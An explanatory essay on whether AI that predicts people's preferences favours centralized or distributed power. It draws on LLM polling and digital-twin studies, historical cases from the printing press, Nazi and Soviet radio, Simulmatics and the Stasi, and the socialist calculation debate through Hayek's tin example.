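# Does AI that predicts people's preferences favor centralized or distributed power?

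## The question and the terms it uses

Preference prediction means estimating what a person or a group wants, believes or will do from data about them. Pollsters, advertisers and police forces did this long before they had computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it much easier. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can guess from someone's public posts how that person would answer a survey. Economists, political scientists and AI developers disagree about whether this will shift power toward governments and dominant firms or toward the people they govern and sell to.

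Suppose a city's mayor wants to sell a public park to a developer. Hardly anyone speaks against the sale at public meetings, because some residents depend on city hall for work and others assume that their neighbours approve. Economists call this preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately wants because of social or official pressure. An analyst then collects residents' public social media posts, has a language model infer each writer's age, education and probable view of the sale, and reweights the results to match the city's census. The analyst estimates that 60 percent of residents oppose the sale.

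Suppose only the mayor sees that figure. She might drop the sale, or she might bring the council vote forward before anyone organizes, promise a playground to the two districts where opposition looks weakest, and have someone find out who wrote the angriest posts. Her opponents would still believe that they are few. Now suppose the local newspaper prints the same figure that morning. Opponents learn that they are the majority, a rival candidate gains a campaign issue, and council members who meant to vote with the mayor start worrying about their own seats.

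Researchers have already used language models to estimate public opinion. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, sampled accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 US presidential election and used a language model to turn the posts into survey-like records. They then applied multilevel regression and post-stratification, a statistical method that estimates opinion for each type of person and weights each type by its share of the population. In an earlier version of the work, *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), the state-level estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. Opinion on a park sale is harder to predict than a presidential vote, though. The survey firm Verasight, which sells polls of real people and so has a stake in the result, tested AI stand-ins for respondents. Morris,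 Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the stand-ins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. With an error that large, the mayor's 60 percent could really be 47 percent, a minority.

Researchers who predict people's preferences have noticed that their work can serve either centralized or distributed power. A French team mapped the political leanings of Twitter users around the 2017 presidential election and published only anonymous totals. In *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, the team warned that anyone with fairly ordinary computing power could catalogue much of a country's electorate by political orientation, and that only the good faith of political leaders would prevent the use of such a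 catalogue for persecution.

### Predicting, observing, identifying and changing

Ballots, purchases, signed petitions and answers to pollsters are all observations. Prediction estimates what nobody observed, either the views of people who were never asked or the answers to questions that nobody posed. The difference matters for power because a resident can hang up on a pollster but has no similar way to decline a prediction, which may rest mostly on data from people who resemble her.

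Identifying a person is a separate task from predicting their preferences. A facial recognition camera can show who is standing in a square, but not what they think. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition purchases by Chinese police, describes AI as a technology of prediction and counts tracking individuals among its uses. That is fair in the statistical sense, since the software predicts which name goes with which face. But evidence that cameras help a government does not show that the government knows what its citizens want. Identification and preference prediction are easy to combine, though, by attaching a predicted opinion to a name.

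Predicting a preference does not change it, but a good prediction helps people who try to change preferences through persuasion, threats or bribes choose whom to target and how.

People may not have fixed preferences for an AI to discover. According to *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), the setting of a decision shapes preferences, and measurement seldom captures them objectively. A predictor can only match a record of what a person said or did, and the two kinds of record are not equally good. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written descriptions of their preferences with their observed choices as ways to predict their next choices. As few as two observed choices predicted as well as the written description. The gap between the two methods was widest among people whose choices followed Allais-type patterns, which are choices between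 gambles that break the consistency rules of standard decision theory. Participants also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the worse one. If these results hold outside the laboratory, a company that logs a person's purchases has better data for predicting her choices than she can provide by describing her preferences to an AI.

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would choose is not consent. This point has already been debated in medicine over the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to infer from population data which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) review the idea sympathetically in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* replies that a patient who writes down her wishes in advance both supplies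 information and authorizes others to act for her, and that no inference can give that authorization in her place. Likewise, in the park example, the mayor would not have held a vote even if the estimate had been 60 percent in favour.

### How a predictor is built

Most predictors are built with supervised learning, which the economist Maximilian Kasy describes in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). The builder needs features, which are the facts known about each person, and labels, which are the outcomes to predict. Kasy's examples include using a job application to predict whether the applicant will join a union, and a browsing history to predict whether the user will click on an advertisement. In the city, the analyst might survey 2,000 residents about the park, using their answers as the labels and their ages, districts, occupations and posts as the features.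 A program then adjusts a model until its outputs fit the answers, and the analyst uses the model to predict everyone else's answers.

Before that last step, the builder tests the program on people whose answers it has not seen. Without this test, the builder cannot tell whether the program has learned a general pattern or memorized the survey. If the survey happened to include three dentists, all against the sale, a flexible enough model will predict that dentists oppose it. Kasy describes this problem, called overfitting, as one of two sources of error. It shrinks as data grow, because accidents average out. The other source, underfitting, comes from a model too simple to follow the real pattern. Making the model more complex reduces underfitting but worsens overfitting unless there are more data. Builders of large neural networks commonly handle this trade-off by stopping the training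 when the error on the held-back data no longer falls.

More data and larger models improve predictions by diminishing amounts. For language models, researchers at Google DeepMind fitted the formula L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training text, and E the error that remains however large N and D become. Multiplying the data by ten roughly halves the last term. Kasy concludes that a company had to buy data and computing power on an enormous scale to dominate the industry, and that this put control into few hands. He also thinks that outside language, data is usually what is scarce. There is only one United States after the 2008 financial crisis to learn from, and a regime that wants to forecast its own overthrow has similarly few cases.

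With a language model, a builder can skip the local survey, describe a person in a prompt and ask how that person would respond. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a study with Serbian participants, used this method to predict reactions to social media posts. The predictions scored 0.29, which is weak on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method required no training data and very little expertise, so a tenants' association could use it as readily as a ministry. Either would need to test it on real people to know how far to trust the result.

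### Accuracy for one person and for a group

A predictor can become more accurate about a group while becoming less accurate about the individuals in it, or the reverse. If 60 of 100 residents oppose the sale, a predictor that marks everyone as opposed is right about 60 people, but its figure for the city, 100 percent, is far too high. A predictor that marks 60 residents at random as opposed gets the city's figure exactly right, but it is right about only 52 people on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

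In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three language models six facts about each of 340 Americans, such as age, education and party, and had the models predict their answers to two questions about vaccines. In reality, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash had the average almost right but put 63 percent of people in one answer category. An ordinary statistical model, fitted to the same six facts and tested on people it had not seen, matched individuals better than the language models in four of six comparisons and tied in the other two. When Huang and Lee rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude's predictions on the other question, about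 federal oversight of vaccine safety, matched individuals better but became less accurate for the group as a whole.

Predictions are also less accurate for some groups than for others. On vaccine safety, Claude was off by 1.6 steps on a five-step scale for Republicans and by 0.6 for Democrats. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, estimates for the whole population on often-polled political questions were within four points of the truth, but errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached thirty for the smallest. A mayor using such estimates might have an accurate figure for the city but a very inaccurate one for a particular neighbourhood.

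Predicting an individual's preferences is also complicated because people change some of their answers when asked the same questions weeks apart. Researchers therefore often divide a predictor's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The most favourable results come from digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that, in one large dataset, twins were right 71.7 percent of the time, or 87.7 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. These figures imply that people repeated their answers about 82 percent of the time.

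Much of the adjusted figure of 87.7 percent can be reached without knowledge of the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) includes results from another set of twins, which reached 86 percent of the benchmark with interviews and surveys and 74 percent with demographic facts alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models answered personality questionnaires much as a typical person would, so a low average error did not show that they captured the person in question. Correlation is a harder measure, because it captures whether the twins of people who differ also differ in the right direction. It averaged about 0.2 across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, according to *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). For identifying which particular residents oppose the mayor, this correlation is more relevant than the 87.7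 percent.

### Centralized and distributed power

Power is centralized when a few actors decide for many others who can hardly refuse, leave or remove them. It is distributed when many actors share the decisions and can refuse, leave, compete with or remove one another. Both are matters of degree. The mayor alone may sign the contract for the park, but she faces elections, courts and the press, and residents can move to another town. Without these limits, her authority to sign would give her far more power.

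Voting is the most familiar check on power in a state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as how people keep a government's goals in line with their own, and adds that those in office can push the other way, for instance by restricting speech. In a market, the equivalent checks are customers' freedom to buy elsewhere and rivals' freedom to enter. Market share is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to these freedoms. The same paper cites a figure of 88 percent for the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in business use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. That market is concentrated, but whether power in it is also centralized depends on how easily customers can switch to another of the three, or to a model they can download and run themselves.

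Centralized and distributed power can each be good or bad. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) recounts how ancient empires centralized to keep order over large territories, often by reducing local autonomy. It uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between "inclusive" institutions, which spread power broadly, and "extractive" ones, which serve a small elite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that wide access to powerful AI systems raises the problem of whether anyone can monitor them. It also matters whom the power is over. A national government that uses prediction to check on corrupt mayors centralizes power within the state, but may well leave the residents of those cities better off.

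### Three uses and three questions

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) starts from the observation that predictions are inputs to decisions. Three kinds of decision matter most for power.

One use of preference prediction is to learn what people want and then give it to them, or at least avoid provoking them. Examples are a mayor who quietly drops a sale that residents would probably oppose and a shop that stocks what its customers are about to ask for. This use requires accurate predictions only for the group as a whole.

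Another use is finding the people who will resist. The group figure helps little here because the holder needs to be right about individuals. This is much harder, especially because organizers are rare, so even a good predictor will flag mostly harmless people.

The remaining use is shaping what people choose, through targeted messages, prices, favours or threats. Beraja and colleagues speak of "targeted sticks and carrots". This use works even with poor predictions. An advertiser who guesses slightly better than chance, millions of times and at almost no cost per guess, still gains overall, because a wrong guess usually results in nothing worse than an ignored message. The Serbian study raises the same concern about actors who run thousands of simulated people at once.

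Interpreting the evidence on any of these uses requires asking who holds the prediction, what it lets them do that they could not do before, and how the people whose preferences are predicted can respond. These questions resemble a test that the economist David Autor (2026) proposes in a review of Kasy's book. Autor wants citizens to ask what objective a system maximizes, with what data and over what choices, and he notes that nobody needs a doctorate in computer science to do so. His questions concern the system's design, but power also depends on the circumstances in which it is used.

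According to Kasy, predictions are held by whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that go into them. This is too simple for some cases. *PoSSUM* (2025) is an open-source protocol for estimating opinion from social media with language models, so a newspaper can make its own estimate of opinion on the park sale, and a leaked estimate is useful to its new readers as well as its owner. Asking which abilities are new avoids crediting AI with old ones, such as the mayor's ability to commission a poll. Prediction gives her speed, secrecy, an answer to a question that residents would not answer honestly, and possibly residents' names. In response, residents can vote, sue, stop posting, post things they do not believe, or run a prediction about the mayor. Most of these responses are unavailable under a dictator, and customers of a firm without competitors are not much better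 off.

### Two opposed answers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, makes one of the strongest statements of the centralizing answer in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who never said so. It could also detect disloyalty as it formed, so that the government could stamp it out. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes balk. Amodei expects machines to remove that limit. He includes AI companies like his own among the possible abusers. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, made an economic version of the argument. He told Axios in 2018 that data and fast computing "allow information to flow very quickly to the center",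 and that central planning could therefore begin to challenge the market.

The opposite answer is that prediction distributes power. Power needs a centre because citizens cannot all take part in every decision, so representatives decide for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, imagines a digital proxy that knows a citizen's political preferences at least as well as she does, follows every issue on the ballot and votes for her in real time. If everyone can afford a predictor that works for them, fewer people have to decide on behalf of others. The market version is a personal agent, an AI system that searches and bargains for one buyer and leaves when a seller's price is too high. Published predictions help as well. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* defends very fine-grained election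 forecasts as potentially good for democracy, against objections about privacy, independent judgment, tactical voting and manipulation.

The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright gave Axios a more cautious view in the same 2018 article. He said that both kinds of government have harnessed radical new technologies before, and that whether a vast system of control can be cheap enough to compete with liberal democracy is "still just a bet". Amodei and AI Frontiers disagree largely because they start from different assumptions. Amodei assumes that populations will have no powerful AI of their own to defend themselves, while the voting proxy in AI Frontiers works only if there are elections and the government accepts the results.

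## Earlier information technologies and who gained from them, 1450 to 1989

Economists and political scientists have closely studied parts of the history behind Wright's remark that both kinds of government have harnessed new technologies. Printing and radio carry messages from a few senders to many people, while opinion polls, computer models of voters and police informers give a few people information about many. Preference prediction is more like polls and informers than radio, but governments and their opponents fought openly over printing and radio, and researchers have measured some of the results.

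### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds (Dittmar 2011, *Information Technology and Economic Change*). A craftsman who knew how to cast type could run a press as a business, but the technique was a trade secret, and nobody published a blueprint for it until 1540. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar 2013) counted more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1450 and 1600.

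Townspeople with some money gained first from printing. Merchants, better-off artisans, lawyers, officials, doctors and teachers bought most of the books. Printers sold them bookkeeping manuals and textbooks of commercial arithmetic, which taught readers to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates. Ports with presses did especially well. People outside the printing towns gained less, because books were heavy and spoiled in the damp. Insuring and transporting 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

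Between 1500 and 1600, cities that already had a press grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities. Printers might have picked cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences who gets a technology but has no other connection to the outcome. Only a few men in Mainz knew the secret of printing at first, and as printers set out to open shops elsewhere, nearby cities tended to get presses sooner.

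Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 1500 half the cities near Mainz had a press but only a tenth of the distant ones did, and that the near cities then grew 20 percentage points more on average. If distance affected growth only through presses, the 40 extra presses per hundred cities caused those 20 extra points, so a press added 20 / 0.4 = 50 points to the growth of a city that got one because it was close. The calculation uses only the differences that distance explains, so it is not biased by printers choosing cities they expected to grow.

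Nobody can prove that distance from Mainz affected city growth only through presses. But Dittmar found that it did not predict growth before printing, and he reported in a summary for VoxEU that distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg had no statistically significant effect.

The clearest political effect of printing came through religion. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert describe in *Freedom of the Press?* how the press helped the Protestant Reformation spread well beyond Luther's city and challenge the Catholic Church's monopoly. Much of the power Rome lost went to German princes rather than ordinary believers. The princes took over church lands and appointments, and after the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 they could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects.

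The Church answered with the Index of Prohibited Books, which remained in effect until 1966, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*. Some printers profited from the new controls. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of one officially approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, while forbidden books went underground or came from presses beyond the censors' reach. The CAGE Research Centre (2022) reports that censorship also encouraged creative people to move to places that resisted it. They could do so because Europe had many rulers who did not cooperate with one another, whereas a single continental empire would have left dissident printers with nowhere to go.

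### Radio

Households could afford to receive radio broadcasts but not to make them. In Germany a monthly subscription cost 2 marks, about the price of a newspaper subscription or four hours' pay for an unskilled worker. By the end of 1933 the country had almost 5 million subscribers among 65 million people. Nine regional companies, which the state postal service had set up with private investors, ran the broadcasting.

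Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, relied on two abrupt changes in what German radio broadcast. Until 1929 it mostly avoided politics. The Weimar government then introduced pro-government political news and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took control of radio. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio four times in the previous ten years, and 28 times in the five weeks before the March election. Hitler himself spoke 16 times.

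To measure the effect, Adena and colleagues used the location and power of the transmitters, together with the terrain, to predict the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, is:

Nazi vote share = b × (slant × exposure) + district effect + election effect + controls

Exposure is the strength of the signal or the share of households with a subscription. Slant is 0 for 1928, −1 for 1929 to 1932, when the news favoured the government, and +1 from 1933. The district effect removes permanent differences between districts, and the election effect removes national swings. A positive b means radio moved votes in the direction of the slant.

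Radio lowered the Nazi vote before January 1933 and raised it afterward. Between 1930 and 1932, a rise of 8.2 percentage points in predicted radio subscriptions reduced the Nazi share of a district's vote by 1.9 points. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent in September 1930 instead of 18.2. They also estimate that if radio had been switched off in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0 percent that March instead of 43.9. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous election.

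Transmitters stood in or near big cities, which differed from the countryside in other ways too, so the comparison depends on statistical controls. A stronger signal made no difference to the Nazi vote in 1928, when the programmes were not political, which is reassuring. The estimates do not mean that radio brought Hitler to power, since President Hindenburg appointed him after an election in which his party had lost ground and had no airtime. In both periods radio helped whoever held the government. A conservative cabinet had put the regional companies under the Ministry of the Interior in the second half of 1932, and Hitler took over that centralized system a few months later.

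Once the Nazi dictatorship was secure, radio propaganda increased deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans. But Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts reduced deportations in places with a sizable Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, so controlling radio did not guarantee that the regime could persuade its listeners.

Stalin's government had no competing radio stations, and people often could not switch off the loudspeakers in workshops and streets. *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) compares Soviet counties whose reception differed because some kinds of ground conduct long radio waves better than others. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength, a typical difference between counties, went with roughly 40 percent more arrests. Courts and officials later reversed more of the sentences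 in counties with strong reception, which Mehmood and colleagues take as a sign that the police were catching more innocent people. In *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, a comment on the paper, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach agrees that broadcasting and repression reinforced each other, but he is not sure that the people later cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest. In either case, the broadcasts gave local police and informers a common list of enemies to look for, but did not give Moscow better knowledge of who opposed it.

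### Opinion polls

Polls provided information about listeners that governments could not get by broadcasting to them. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about ten million ballots to people on lists such as telephone directories and car registrations. More than two million came back, and the magazine forecast that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt, who then won about 61 percent of the vote. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly with around 50,000 interviews, because his interviewers chose people to match the population by characteristics such as sex, age and income. Newspapers across the country shared the cost of his polls by subscribing to his column, so both parties and the public saw the same figures.

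Politicians soon wanted polling figures that their rivals did not have. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, supplied Roosevelt with private surveys during the Second World War, and Louis Harris polled for John F. Kennedy in 1960.

Gallup believed that polls would strengthen ordinary people against the pressure groups that claimed to speak for them. The political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg argued roughly the opposite in *The Captive Public* (1986). Before polling, governments learned about discontent mainly from strikes, marches and petitions, when people had already organized. Polls let officials find out earlier and make a small concession, or change how they present a policy, while opponents are still scattered. Ginsberg's argument is plausible but hard to test, because no one has found otherwise similar governments of which only some had polls.

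### Simulmatics and the 480 types of voter

The advertising man Edward Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959. It was the first company to sell preference prediction by computer. Its researchers included the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, the psychologist Robert Abelson and the sociologist William McPhee. Democratic donors paid for the first project. Newton Minow, a lawyer close to the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson, thought the scheme could not work, was immoral and should be illegal.

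At first, Simulmatics bought the punch cards of old Gallup and Roper surveys instead of doing its own polling. It eventually bought more than 60 surveys, with over 100,000 interviews going back to 1952. A single poll included too few members of most small groups to reveal much about them, but the pooled surveys included enough. Pool and Abelson described the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). They sorted respondents into 480 types by region, size of town, income, race, religion, sex and party. One type was lower-income white Catholic women in eastern cities who voted Democratic. They also grouped the survey questions into 52 clusters, such as foreign aid or civil rights. The resulting table had 24,960 cells, one for each type and cluster, recording how many people of that type had answered and what share were for, against or undecided.

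To estimate opinion in a state, the program weighted each voter type by its share of the state's voters. Cerina and Duch's method does the same but adds a statistical model for types with few respondents. The program treated voters of the same type as having the same opinions wherever in the region they lived.

The program could also simulate hypothetical events, and in August 1960 the Kennedy campaign ordered reports that included one on what would happen if his Catholicism became the main issue of the election. Pool and Abelson wrote rules for each group of voters. They assumed, for example, that Protestant Democrats would desert Kennedy in proportion to how often voters of their type had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic, and that some Catholic Republicans would switch to him. The simulation suggested that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his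 religion, and that an open fight over bigotry would win him Catholic and minority voters. Simulmatics advised him to confront the issue.

He did so in a well-known speech to Protestant ministers in Houston that September, and he won the election. Greenfield's company took a good deal of credit afterward, and a magazine article made the "people machine" famous. Kennedy's aides denied having used it. A sensible adviser might have given the same advice without a computer, so there is no way to tell whether the report changed anything.

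The forecast was better than the sceptics expected. Outside the South, the simulated state results correlated at 0.82 with the actual vote, although the opinion data were at least two years old. The program therefore ranked the states well from most to least favourable to Kennedy. Even with that correlation, its estimates could still have been several points too high or too low in every state, which would be enough to predict the wrong winner in an election that Kennedy won by less than 0.2 points nationally.

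Simulmatics's later ventures went badly. It sold advertisers a simulated population for testing campaigns, but the large agencies could build their own. Its attempt to analyse the 1962 election returns for the *New York Times* was an embarrassment. From 1966 it ran surveys in Vietnamese villages for the US Defense Department, whose officials came to doubt the quality of the work. It went bankrupt in 1970. In *If Then* (2020), the historian Jill Lepore blames scarce data, weak models and slow computers, along with poor management. The company had an average of about 200 interviews per voter type, but most surveys asked about only a few of the 52 topics, and none asked about an issue that had not yet come up.

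### From the mainframe to the personal computer

Simulmatics added to a wider fear of computers as instruments of central control. In the 1960s a computer filled a room, and only governments, universities and large companies could afford one. IBM's System/360 computers, launched in 1964, rented for $2,700 to $115,000 a month. Student protesters at Berkeley wore punch cards to symbolize how the university treated them. Soviet planners hoped computers would let them run a whole economy.

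In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a National Data Center to bring together statistical records from federal agencies. A House subcommittee held hearings the next year, the press wrote about dossiers on every citizen, and the center was never built. Paul Baran, an engineer who had designed an early scheme for computer networks, told the subcommittee that stopping the center would not remove the danger, because separate computers that could exchange records over telephone lines would together work much like a single data center.

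The personal computer spread computing power more widely. The Altair 8800, a kit for hobbyists, cost about $400 in 1975, and by 1989 around 15 percent of American households had a computer. Hobbyists gained first, then small businesses, which could use a spreadsheet for work that had previously required a finance department. Large organizations gained too, because falling computer prices let credit bureaus and direct-mail companies keep bigger files on more people. Before the internet, a home computer let its owner calculate cheaply but provided no information about anyone else, so even a fast one could not have predicted how a neighbour would vote.

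### Informers in East Germany and Poland

Communist governments in Europe relied mostly on people for surveillance. East Germany's ruling party had an institute for opinion polling from 1964, but it kept the results secret and closed the institute in 1979. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was far larger. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than one percent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi used what it learned for preventive repression. Students it suspected of hostile views lost their university places, employees missed promotions, and officers spread distorted stories to discredit people before they could organize.

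In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how Stasi surveillance affected people after East Germany ceased to exist. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful, which would make a simple comparison of places with many and few informers misleading. Districts had no power to make laws, but each had its own Stasi office with its own recruiting practices, so two similar counties could have quite different numbers of informers. They used the average density of informers in the rest of the district as an instrumental variable, since it reflects the district office's practices and leaves out anything peculiar to the county itself.

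In surveys and income records after reunification, people from more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, about a third of the average, lowered the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, cut monthly income by 84 euros and raised the time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Lichter and colleagues found no such differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, which suggests that the Stasi caused the later ones. Because every county had informers, their method cannot measure the effect of living under the Stasi compared with not living under it.

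Evidence from Poland suggests a different effect on resistance while the regime was still in place. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) studied 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, a mining and industrial region. They counted secret police officers using declassified files, and protests from 1980 to 1986 using the archives of Solidarność, the independent trade union. They measured sabotage by the value of the work residents did on "voluntary" Saturdays in the late 1970s, reasoning that people who resented the regime signed the attendance list and then did little. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

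The police may have sent officers to places where they expected trouble, so here too the researchers needed an instrumental variable, and Hager and Krakowski used the presence of corrupted Catholic priests. After the war the secret police blackmailed or persuaded some priests to spy and to help recruit other informers. The Church, not the state, decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy, so whether a town had a priest whom the police could corrupt was close to random. Corrupted priests were no more common in towns that had seen protests in the 1940s. Using only the differences in police presence that corrupted priests explain, Hager and Krakowski estimate that each officer raised protest by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations and lowered sabotage by 0.13 to 0.16. Still, a spying priest might have turned his parish against the authorities directly, and the method would then attribute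 his effect to the police.

Interviews and memoirs suggest that people protested more because they were angry at being watched, and because those whose neighbours suspected them of informing wanted to show publicly that they weren't informers. Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society that hosted an opposition group and gained its trust by taking part in a hunger strike. In the terms of the park example, surveillance gave some people a reason to stop falsifying their preferences. Sabotage may have fallen because union leaders policed their own members to avoid giving the government an excuse for violence.

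The two studies are compatible because they look at different outcomes, distrust of strangers in the 2000s and strikes in the 1980s. Polish workers, unlike East Germans, also had a national union that could turn anger into action. Hager and Krakowski think the anger depended on surveillance being clumsy enough to notice. They suspect that digital surveillance, which is harder to see and needs no informers, would provoke less protest.

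### Do technologies have a political direction?

Ithiel de Sola Pool, the Simulmatics co-founder, argued in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that freedom does better when the means of communication are dispersed and easy to get, like printing presses and microcomputers, and that central control is more likely when they are scarce and concentrated. On his account, the political effect of printing or computing depends on how many people can own the equipment.

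Pool's rule, that dispersed media favour freedom and concentrated media favour central control, fits German radio. The stations served each government in turn because they were few and the state could take them over. The rule fits printing less well. Presses were dispersed, yet censorship worked where rulers could enforce it, and princes gained more from the Reformation than most of their subjects did. The rule fits personal computers only in that the machines were dispersed, since governments and large companies kept most of the records about people.

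For preference prediction, the number of people who can run a model may matter less than who has data on whom and what the people in the data can do about it. Kennedy's voters could have voted for Nixon whatever Simulmatics' 480 voter types implied, while East Germans could not vote the Stasi out and could not see their files until the government fell. Simulmatics predicted how types of voter would behave and never tried to pick out individuals. The Stasi did pick out individuals, but it needed an enormous number of people to watch them. No government before 1989 could both predict preferences and pick out individuals without that much labor, so none of these cases shows directly what would happen if one could.

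Some of the best evidence also comes from regimes that collapsed, which is why researchers can read the files of the Stasi and the Polish secret police. Secret police forces that kept their governments in power have mostly not opened their archives, so the available evidence may make surveillance look less effective than it was.

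## Can a central planner know enough? The debate from 1920 to 2026

Communist governments needed to know what people wanted as well as who opposed them, because officials, rather than buyers and sellers, decided how much steel, bread and housing to produce. Economists had been arguing about whether anyone could do this well since 1920, when the socialist calculation debate began. One side held that a central authority could never learn enough about people's wants and circumstances to plan for them. If AI can now supply that knowledge, a major practical argument for leaving economic decisions to many separate people becomes weaker.

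### Mises, Lange and the planning board

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, a 1920 essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, started the debate. Suppose an official has to choose between running a railway through a mountain and running it around. The tunnel takes more labour and explosives, and the detour takes more steel and land. A private company can add up the cost of each route because the owners of steelworks and land sell to whoever offers most, which gives steel and land a price. If the state owns all the steelworks and land, nobody buys or sells steel or land, so the official has no prices to use in adding up tonnes, hours and hectares.

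Mises accepted that a socialist state could keep money and markets for consumer goods. It might know that people want bread but still have no way to find the least wasteful method of producing it. Prices left over from capitalism would not help for long. In a later text on Econlib, Mises asks what use a planner in 1949 could make of the prices of 1900.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a state could find the missing prices by trial and error. People would still buy consumer goods freely. A central planning board would announce a price for every industrial material, and the managers of state factories would have to plan production at those prices as private entrepreneurs would. The board would raise the price of steel whenever managers ordered more than there was, and lower it whenever steel piled up. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody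 could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. Lange later summarized his answer in *The Computer and the Market*, saying that nobody had to solve them because repeated adjustment would arrive at the same prices.

### Hayek's argument, with two goods

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners' main problem is getting the knowledge they need, rather than doing the calculations. Production depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, a worker with an unused skill or a ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date, and people often could not put it into words for an official. Officials compiling statistics must group items that differ in quality or location, and so lose details that a decision may depend on.

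Hayek's example was tin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 tonnes of tin a year and uses it only for food cans and toys. At a price of p thousand dollars a tonne, the can maker buys 70 − p tonnes and the toy maker buys 70 − 3p. When p is 10, they buy 60 and 40 tonnes, which uses up the supply. The toy maker's purchases fall faster as the price rises because she could make some of her toys from wood. She knows of a nearby sawmill with idle machines and has told nobody about it.

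Then a mine floods and the supply falls to 80 tonnes. Buyers bid up the price until 140 − 4p = 80, which happens at $15,000 a tonne. The can maker now buys 55 tonnes and the toy maker 25. A planner who knew about the mine but not the sawmill might have cut both by a fifth, to 48 and 32 tonnes. The can maker would then pay $22,000 for one more tonne, while the toy maker would give one up for about $12,700, so some of the toy maker's tin would be worth more to the can maker.

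The can maker also benefits from the sawmill. If the toy maker could not switch to wood and bought 50 − p tonnes, the price would rise to 20 and the can maker would buy only 50 tonnes. Because the price rises only to 15, he can buy five more. Neither he nor anyone in the government needs to know about the sawmill or the flood for this to happen.

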